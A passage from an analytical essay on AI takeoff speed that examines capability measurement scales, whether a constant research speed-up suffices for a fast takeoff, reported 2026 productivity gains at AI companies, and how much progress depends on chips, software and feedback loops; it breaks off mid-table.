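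Even the apparent acceleration in 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, but a simple linear trend best fitted the fourth, WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, and Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it. Lewis suspects that new benchmarks account for some of the acceleration elsewhere. Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward separated strong models from weak ones more sharply, and tested reasoning just as developers began to train models for it. METR's task set also changes from very short tasks to longer ones at about the level that models had reached by then. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because models may really have improved faster at the same time.

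### What does not depend on the scale

Changing the scale does not change the date on which AI passes a given threshold, as long as the threshold is an achievement, such as beating the world champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. That figure is the same whether one plots ratings, odds or any other measure that keeps the programs in the same order. But whether an AI is "a thousand times more intelligent than a person" depends on the scale, and so does any calculation of how long a thousandfold rise would take.

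Rescaling doesn't change how the models rank, but choosing different tasks can. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads on the overall index and in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering, 167 against 164 (Epoch AI's September figures). Anyone forecasting the date when AI will pass "human level" therefore has to specify the tasks.

The speed-up factor is the same whether capability is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose people working without AI would reach capability A(t) after t years. If AI makes progress ten times faster, capability after t years is A(10t), in Ord's notation. On a logarithmic scale, it is log A(10t), so each calendar year still brings ten years of ordinary progress.

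In Epoch's two trends, the index first rose 6 points a year and later 14. Whatever caused the change, newer models gained in one year what would have taken 2.3 years at the older rate. Replacing the index with its exponential would turn both lines into curves, but the newer trend would still cover 2.3 years of the older one each year. The 2.3-year figure assumes that the older trend would have continued. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is the same kind of ratio. According to Globaia, the benchmark trend in METR's assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the index.

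For many pairs of measures, switching from one to the other also makes no difference to whether growth is singular. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. If A = 1/(T − t), both A and log A become infinite at time T, although log A grows far more slowly and, in base 10, is only 6 when A reaches a million.

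The growth exponent p in dA/dt = kA^p is less stable. Measuring A^m instead of A, for any positive m, changes the exponent to 1 + (p − 1)/m. If p = 2, squaring the measure lowers the exponent to 1.5, and taking its square root raises it to 3. Raising A to a positive power never moves the exponent from one side of 1 to the other. Taking a logarithm can change more, turning exponential growth (p = 1) into linear growth (p = 0), but it can't remove or create a singularity.

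### How a time horizon could become infinite

Measures that are not similar can differ even in whether they show a singularity. In the weather record that Thorstad cites as linear, the average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and a straight line through those points reaches zero around 2065. If one measured accuracy as 1 divided by the error, the same line would become a hyperbola that reaches infinity in that year. That infinity would only mean that the forecasts were exactly right, if the trend could continue that far.

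Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. His example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it isn't paradoxical.

A time horizon can become infinite in a similar way. In METR's formula, the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The table shows how the horizon changes if α stays at 2 while β falls. The model's success rate on one-minute tasks stays at 88%, but task length matters less and less.

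| β | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 17 hours |
| 0.1 | 75% | about 9 working years |
| 0.05 | 83% | about 9 million working years |
| 0 | 88% | infinite |

The model's success rate on eight-hour tasks rises by only about 33 percentage points, yet its time horizon goes from 17 hours to infinity, even though it still fails 12% of the time on tasks of every length. In practice, the formula might stop fitting long before the horizon becomes infinite, since METR has few tasks that take people more than a day.

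An infinite time horizon would cover only the kinds of tasks METR uses. Ord notes that a system with one might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing. He also doubts that an unbounded time horizon would by itself lead to ever-shorter rounds of research, because a time horizon measures how long a task can be, not how fast the AI works.

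### The scale that matters for research

Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing brings at best linear gains is therefore not true in general. It holds for Elo ratings but not for the odds of winning, and there is no special reason to prefer either scale as a measure of intelligence. People who expect an intelligence explosion also don't have to accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, because they need not assume that intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors.

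But changing the scale doesn't help Thorstad's opponents much. He invited them to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had. METR's time horizon, introduced a year later, does grow exponentially. He could reply that a measure helps them only if it tracks the ability to improve AI, and neither METR's exponential trend nor Epoch's linear one shows that its measure does.

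A research loop does give a reason to prefer one scale. The amount of research AI does feeds back into progress, and one can measure that amount in human researchers. This scale has a real zero, and doubling on it means the work of twice as many people. The economists' model uses this scale when it sets research labor L equal to chips times software efficiency, C × A. Plotting the square root of A instead wouldn't change the prediction, because one would have to square it again to calculate the labor.

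On this scale, evidence could test Thorstad's objection. If each tenfold increase in computing added the work of a fixed number of researchers, research labor would grow only linearly as computing grew exponentially. If each tenfold increase instead multiplied research labor by a constant factor, as it multiplies the odds of winning in chess, research labor would grow exponentially too. Chess ratings can't show which is closer to the truth, and current AI measures give only indirect evidence. A model can improve on both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon by getting better at problems that a program can score, even if it still struggles with open-ended research, such as designing new evaluations.

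## Whether steady progress at a faster pace would be enough

Ord shows how hard it is for growth to become singular, but argues that a fast takeoff may not need acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of human-speed progress. Many of the same dangers would follow, "even without any change in the fundamental shape of the curve".

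Several of the dangers he describes depend only on the pace of progress. At ten times the old speed, a rival three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. A company that released a model every six months would put five years of such progress into each release, so society would have fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately capable systems. Safety research and public debate could also fall behind if AI sped them up less than it sped up capabilities research.

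Steady progress at a faster pace would be enough for the weak version of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's singularity hypothesis, which requires only that progress be rapid once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong version also requires sustained acceleration, which they defend with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. Thorstad argues against a hypothesis that includes acceleration, so some of his arguments don't apply to the weak version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another reply to the philosophical critics, rates the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

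Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) likewise separates the initial speed-up from later acceleration. The initial speed-up is how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over research from humans. Progress then accelerates if each step in capability, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. If steps that used to take two years each now all took ten weeks, progress would be about ten times faster but would not be accelerating.

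### How long it takes to close a gap

Suppose getting from human-level to far superhuman AI would take people G years of research without AI's help. If research went faster by a constant factor f, it would take G/f years.

| Speed-up factor | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 30 | 2 months | 8 months |
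| 100 | 18 days | 2.4 months |

A tenfold speed-up is enough for a fast takeoff even if the gap is 20 years, but a twofold speed-up is enough only if the gap is much smaller. The size of the gap, which nobody has measured, therefore matters as much as the speed-up.

According to a reader's comment on the newsletter Interconnects, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* allows about five years of unaided human research for one stage of progress, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The scenario's research supplement estimates that superhuman coders would speed up research fivefold, which would cut the five years to one. The commenter expects a speedup of about threefold, which would cut them to 20 months. Both calculations hold the speedup constant, but in the scenario it rises during this stage.

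In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden point out that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and three more to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At ten times the pace, those six years of progress would take about seven months.

They also convert six years of progress into AI labor, using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Effective compute for developing AI has grown about tenfold a year, so it would grow a millionfold in six. Greenblatt thinks this might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert is ahead of a median one. If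 that counts as far superhuman, AI at the level of top experts is only six years of progress away from it, and even doubling the pace would cut that to three years.

Whether linear gains in capability are slow depends on how large they are. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that AI progress would be slow if linear gains required exponential growth in effective compute. Effective compute has grown exponentially for a decade while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, yet six years of that progress took AI from GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent, to o3.

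### Which quantity has to grow steadily

Linear progress would be enough on some scales but not on others. In Jones's model, software efficiency can grow linearly in two cases. If research effort is fixed, growth is linear when β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, equals 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth is linear when β equals 1 + λ, because the growing difficulty then exactly cancels the effect of the extra AI labor. Ord describes a third case, in which progress approaches a straight line because the rounds of research reach a minimum length and each adds a fixed amount.

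Linear growth in efficiency would not stay ahead of the existing exponential trend for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Suppose AI took over the research, improved efficiency at ten times that rate on the first day, and then kept adding the same amount every day. After one year, efficiency would be 12 times its starting level, compared with 3 times on the old trend, but the old trend would catch up after a little over three years. A thousandfold gain would take about 91 years with linear growth and a little over 6 on the old trend.

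Under Ord's A(10t), progress follows the same curve as it would have with human researchers, but ten times faster. If people triple efficiency every year, a tenfold speed-up triples it every five weeks, or about 59,000-fold a year. This progress is linear only on a scale where human-driven progress was already linear, such as the logarithm of efficiency. A steeper straight line on that scale is enough for a fast takeoff, but it can require an enormous increase in efficiency every year, so a constant speed-up is a stronger assumption than it sounds.

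### More researchers don't make a lasting speed-up

The old trend depended on a growing research workforce. Tadepalli estimates, from the number of staff at leading AI companies, that research effort grew by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. A company that tried to speed up by running ten times as many AI researchers as it had human ones would therefore fall behind the trend if it didn't keep adding more, however many it started with.

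Jones's model makes it possible to calculate how quickly this would happen. Over long stretches, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by about the same factor, so progress follows the logarithm of all the research done so far. If effort has always grown at 0.86 log points a year and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, all past research equals 1/0.86, or about 1.16, years of work by today's staff. A workforce n times as large, held at that size for t years, then produces

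years of trend progress = ln(1 + 0.86nt) / 0.86

The returns ratio r drops out because it affects the old trend and the new progress equally.

| Size of workforce (today = 1) | Trend progress in first year | In second year | Pace at end of first year (trend = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 years | 0.8 years | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 |

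The tenfold workforce starts out ten times as fast as the old trend. Within six weeks it has done as much research as the field had done in its whole history. Each further month of work adds proportionally less to the total, and by the end of the first year progress has slowed to about its old pace. A hundredfold workforce gets twice as far as the tenfold one in the first year but is hardly any faster in the second.

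Duplicated effort further slows progress in the first year. If λ is 0.6, the tenfold workforce makes about 2.2 years of trend progress that year instead of 2.6. AI researchers might duplicate more work than people do, since copies of one system are likely to have the same blind spots. But a company can copy its best AI researcher as often as it likes, whereas hiring more people usually means accepting less talented ones.

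On these assumptions, a tenfold workforce that never grew would need more than three million years to close a 20-year gap. That figure is not a literal prediction, because it extends a simple formula far beyond the data, but it shows how much the meaning of "20 years of progress" depends on a workforce that more than doubles every year. Since even a steady pace may require ever more effort, Thorstad's argument from falling research productivity threatens the weak singularity hypothesis as well as the strong one.

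### An AI workforce that keeps growing

The natural reply is that an AI workforce would grow. A company can run more AI researchers whenever it gets more chips or makes its software more efficient, without finding and training people.

To sustain a speed-up factor of f, the logarithm of research effort has to rise f times as fast as it did when people did the work. A factor of 2 requires effort to grow 5.6-fold a year, and a factor of 3 requires 13-fold growth. A factor of 10 requires growth of about 5,400-fold a year, or a doubling every 29 days.

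Current trends would supply only part of this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold gain in computing per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in investment and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, then round down. If the AI workforce grew at the same rate, it would sustain a speed-up factor of about 2.7 without further feedback.

Feedback would add to this. Suppose AI does all the research and the logarithm of its chip supply rises by c each year. The new chips increase research effort by c, which improves software by rc. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which adds rc to effort and improves software by a further r²c, and so on. If r is below 1, the additions form a series with a finite sum:

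growth of research effort = c + rc + r²c + … = c / (1 − r)

Dividing this by 0.86 gives the long-run speed-up factor for software research. The table compares the rate of chip growth when only the price of computing improves with the rate when investment also keeps rising.

| Growth in research chips | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 3.75-fold a year | 3.1 | 6.1 | 15 |

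Any r below 1 eventually leads to a constant speed-up, as long as the chip supply keeps growing exponentially, while an r of 1 or more leads to acceleration. The size of the constant speed-up varies widely, and in one case the AI-driven pace ends up slightly slower than the human-driven one. The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that experiments don't delay it.

If the stock of chips is fixed, an r below 1 makes the speed-up fade, but it may fade slowly, and progress could still be fast enough to cause alarm. In the earlier example, λ is 0.6, β is 0.7 and r is 0.86. If AI starts out improving software at ten times the old rate of threefold a year, the speed-up falls from 10 times to 5 times by the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold. That thousandfold gain still takes only 11 months, compared with seven and a half if the speed-up had stayed at 10 times.

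A fast takeoff is therefore possible without acceleration if the speed-up factor is at least the size of the gap divided by the time allowed, and research effort grows fast enough to sustain that factor until the gap closes. Closing a 20-year gap in three years takes an average factor of about 7. Under the simple model, sustaining that factor requires effort to grow roughly 300-fold a year, which is far beyond current trends. Closing a six-year gap in the same time takes a factor of 2 and requires effort to grow 5.6-fold a year, which isn't far beyond current trends.

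### Forecasts of compressed progress

The most detailed forecast of such a speed-up is Forethought's simulation. It begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses to understand the work or check that it is safe. The simulation assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more chips. With no added chips, fitting three years of overall progress into one therefore takes six years' worth of software progress.

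Davidson and Houlden assume that 900 times the labor would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The factor is far below 900 because researchers get in one another's way and have to share chips for experiments.

The estimates behind this range vary widely. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much faster overall progress would be, gave factors from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. Another estimate is based on interviews in which researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by 40%. With some further assumptions, this implies that software progress would speed up by a factor of about 21.

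The simulation also varies the returns ratio and how much software can still improve, which Davidson and Houlden assume is between 6 and 16 years' worth of overall progress. If reaching far superhuman AI took 20 years' worth, software improvements alone would run out first at any pace, whether constant or accelerating.

They put the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in ten or more at about 20%. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works. They say the exact numbers shouldn't be trusted, but the broad conclusion also held when they had the AIs retrain new models from scratch and when they let automation arrive gradually.

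Their assumptions also show how much of the forecast depends on acceleration. If the software speed-up stayed at its initial level for a year, making three years of overall progress in that year would require a speed-up of at least 6 times, and making ten years of progress would require at least 20 times. The last column of the table gives the probabilities of speed-ups that large, based on the distribution they assume for the initial speed-up.

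| Progress | Time | Forethought's forecast | If the initial pace stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | about 20% | at most 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

Acceleration makes almost no difference to the chance of three years' progress in one year. The pace rises in some runs of the simulation and falls in others, and for this outcome the effects roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters much more over four months, where it about doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for all of the chance of ten years' progress. The 17% figure is an upper limit because it ignores the limits of software. The initial speed-up therefore provides most of the support for the weak singularity hypothesis, but the most abrupt takeoffs depend on acceleration.

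In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. This average speed-up of 10 times would have to last much longer than the single year in the Forethought simulation. It would also have to extend to fields like medicine and manufacturing, where experiments and construction take time that faster thinking can't remove. A century of technological progress in a decade could therefore be harder to achieve than a decade of AI software progress in a year, even though the speed-up is the same.

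### Speed-ups at AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps their research. Most of these figures measure tasks or code, which can grow much faster than research progress.

One possible measure is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete unaided, but doubling that share doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose all the tasks in a researcher's job take equally long, the agents' share takes no human time, and the researcher does the rest at the usual speed. The researcher then finishes the job about 1.3 times as fast if agents complete 25% of the tasks, and twice as fast if they complete 50%. The true gain could be smaller, since someone has to assign the tasks and check the results, or larger if agents do work that nobody would otherwise have time for.

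Anthropic's best-known figure is that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the model Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower and cites METR research that found developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

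Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the increase in code implies about research. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applies several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

An eightfold increase in code is suggestive but hard to interpret. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and coding became eight times as fast. They would finish projects about 1.8 times as fast, and if each project still needed the same amount of code, they would write only about 1.8 times as much of it. An eightfold increase must therefore mean that research sped up by more than this, that each project now uses far more code, or both. Extra code may make a project better, but AI systems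 can also write longer code than people would to do the same job.

In a survey, METR (2026) tries to avoid this problem by asking about speed and value separately. Speed is the difference in how long tasks take, and value is what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Someone who uses AI to make ten extra charts in an hour may have done a day's work in that hour, but the charts may add little to the project.

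Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the public can't tell what the fourfold claim means, and says that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its timelines. It wants companies to track "serial labor acceleration", meaning how much faster the whole staff would have to work to match the benefit it gets from AI. It considers surveys of employees and managers one of the best available ways to estimate this, especially for models that a company hasn't released. Outsiders have little other evidence. METR, reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that the section on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

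Even a true fourfold gain in labor would speed up AI progress by less than a factor of 4. In the Forethought simulation, 900 times the labor makes software progress 8 times as fast in the median case. If the same power law applied to smaller increases, four times the labor would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Overall AI progress would then be about 1.3 times as fast, assuming chips kept contributing at their old rate.

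METR's October estimate for Anthropic, a factor of about 2, is higher. It is a direct estimate of the speed-up, unlike counts of tasks or code, but it also includes any effect of extra staff and chips. The baseline is a period when AI was already helping with some of the coding, so the speed-up relative to people working alone could be higher. At a constant factor of 2, a 20-year gap would close in ten years and a six-year gap in three.

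## How much recent AI progress depends on chips

AI companies sped up their research in 2026 while their computing power was also growing fast, so it is hard to say how much of the speed-up came from chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". If that is right, a slowdown in chips would also delay the progress predicted by forecasts that don't explicitly include chips, such as extrapolations of METR's time horizon. People use "Moore's law" for at least four different quantities, and the length of the delay would depend on which of them slows down.

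Transistor density, the number of transistors that fit on a given area of silicon, is closest to the original meaning of chip scaling. Computing per dollar also depends on chip design, number formats and what manufacturers charge. The number of chips built depends on budgets and factories. Training compute, the total computing used to train one model, depends on how many chips a company uses and for how long.

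| Quantity | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (doubling every two years) | 1.4-fold |
| AI computing per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| AI chips built | about 1.8-fold |
| Training compute of the largest models | 4.2-fold |

The figure for chips built is a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each chip is 1.4 times as fast as a year earlier, the number of chips added each quarter must have grown about 1.8-fold a year.

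Training compute grows about as much in one year as transistor counts do in four, so most of its growth must come from something other than smaller transistors.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute for the largest models since 2018 into three factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from the logarithm of its growth rate.

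| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per training run | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

Companies have also learned to keep their chips busier during training, but that added only about 10% a year among the few models with data. The breakdown probably describes the years before 2024 better than the present, because data on training compute have been scarce since then (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

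More chips and longer runs both add to spending, since a chip used on one model for six months can't do other work in that time. By this count, spending accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs directly and found that the price of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year, so spending's share was about 60%. The two estimates cover different periods, but in both, spending contributed more than better chips did.

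Recent company figures show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annual rate of spending rose about 90-fold, while the amount of computing a dollar buys rose only about 3.5-fold. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Nearly three-quarters of that doubling came from shipping more chips.

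Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029, when they reach a practical limit of about nine months. Rather than train for longer than that, a company would do better to start later with newer chips and better software. The limit would therefore be somewhat longer if chips and software stopped improving. If runs stay at nine months and the other two trends continue, training compute will grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, unless companies put even more chips into each run.

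### Capacity and prices in 2026

The world's supply of AI computing is growing at about that slower rate. Epoch AI reports that total capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and is now growing 2.5-fold. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

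Two parts of the supply have grown faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. A company can therefore still train larger models by concentrating more of the world's chips in one place, but only until no more chips are available. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic. If AI systems take over research, this capacity will limit how many of them can work at once.

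The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen much faster than the price of computing. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score, with a 40-fold decline for GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and offer these models, so competition keeps profit margins low. As Tadepalli summarizes their results, hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold. Most of the decline would therefore have continued even if hardware had stopped getting cheaper.

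Some of the algorithmic saving, however, comes from computing done earlier. A company can train a small model on the output of a large one, or train it on far more data than would normally be worthwhile. Both methods use more compute in training so that the small model needs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction in the compute needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If training compute stopped growing, companies would be less able to reduce running compute in this way.

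### How much of the progress is software

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated hardware from software in METR's trend. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If all growth rates are logarithmic, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

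A comparison of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave a γ of about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. Models in one family use the same algorithms, so differences between them come almost entirely from training compute. Compute grew too slowly to explain the whole rise in time horizons, and explaining the rest required algorithms to become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. This estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

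Tadepalli combines the 3.5-fold figure with 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute and attributes 46% of time-horizon growth to software, with a range of 31% to 71%. His estimates from two other data sources are 52% and 40%. So software and hardware have probably contributed about equally.

It doesn't follow that AI would keep improving at about half its old pace if compute stopped growing. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that this experimental compute is the only thing that limits them. They use Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of labor. In the long run, this gives

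growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Both terms in the first equation are now proportional to the growth of compute, so halving that growth also halves the growth of time horizons. In the model, all future progress therefore depends on chips, even though software accounts for 46% of past progress.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as under the old trend. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. The delays would also be longer if each increase in compute helped less than the last, and there were weak signs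 of this in the two model families.

Those dates are already too late, because they start from time horizons doubling every seven months, and recently they have doubled every three to four months or so. The predicted relation between compute and progress could still hold. Its weakest point is the assumption that labor doesn't matter. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't add AI researchers, and they acknowledge that their assumption about labor rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model isn't evidence against one.

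### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Software could also depend on chips if the best algorithms show their full advantage only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy.

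Most of the innovations individually reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, which includes the change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models use today. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the innovations partly overlapped. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and for techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

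Scale explained most of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing, from 7.9-fold at low accuracy to 29-fold at higher accuracy. Extended to the largest training runs of 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold advantage. Developers gained a further 3.7-fold by better balancing model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

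Someone with a small, fixed amount of computing would have seen much less progress. At 10^16 operations per training run, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in a decade.

The large figures are extrapolations. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the models of 2023 were thousands of times larger. Their study also predates reasoning models and includes no experiments on data. But within the tested range, the transformer and the LSTM improved at clearly different rates. Many forecasts therefore describe the past poorly when they assume that algorithms improve at one constant yearly rate at every scale.

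Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for a feedback loop. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms help. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the algorithms do nothing until more chips raise T. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could then invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use.

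They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't show how well this would work, because the leading companies have never had to work with a fixed stock for long.

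### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for Forethought, divides the research loop into three according to what AI improves. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI makes each chip better by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories to make more chips.

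| Loop | Main delay in each round | Growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to produce a stock of new chips | a further 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | a further 10^5-fold |

Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would raise the last figure by another nine orders of magnitude. All three figures are rough estimates of the physical limits on progress, and other obstacles could stop it much earlier.

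Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip technology is harder to automate because specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down, and testing a new idea often requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

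A software intelligence explosion uses only the software loop and needs no new chips. If that loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, it could still accelerate in combination with better chips from existing factories. Davidson and colleagues call this an AI-technology explosion, or a full-stack explosion if it also requires new factories. They put the chance of acceleration after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology and 90% with all three loops, leaving aside regulation, war and similar obstacles.

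Each added loop raises the odds of an explosion by giving AI another way to increase its own computing power, but it also makes the explosion less sudden. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, and at that rate it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. So even if AI designed a new generation of chips overnight, it would take months for them to make up much of the total.

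The production loop depends least on Moore's law. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of robots and chips they can build, even if the chips never improve. Output then grows exponentially, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, as long as raw materials don't become too hard to extract.

Cunningham and colleagues add a financial feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. This loop is already operating and doesn't require AI to do any research. But it is weaker than it looks, because most of what AI companies spend comes from money raised on investors' expectations rather than from current revenue.

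### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI systems doing research would run out of computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models, with the rest going to experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model. These systems would also need chips to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

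The severity of the shortage would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, research needs labor and computing in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Between zero and 1, extra researchers help up to a ceiling, which disappears at 1 or above. The table shows the effect of having a thousand times as much research labor with the same number of chips, assuming the standard formula and equal initial weights for labor and computing.

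| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research input |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
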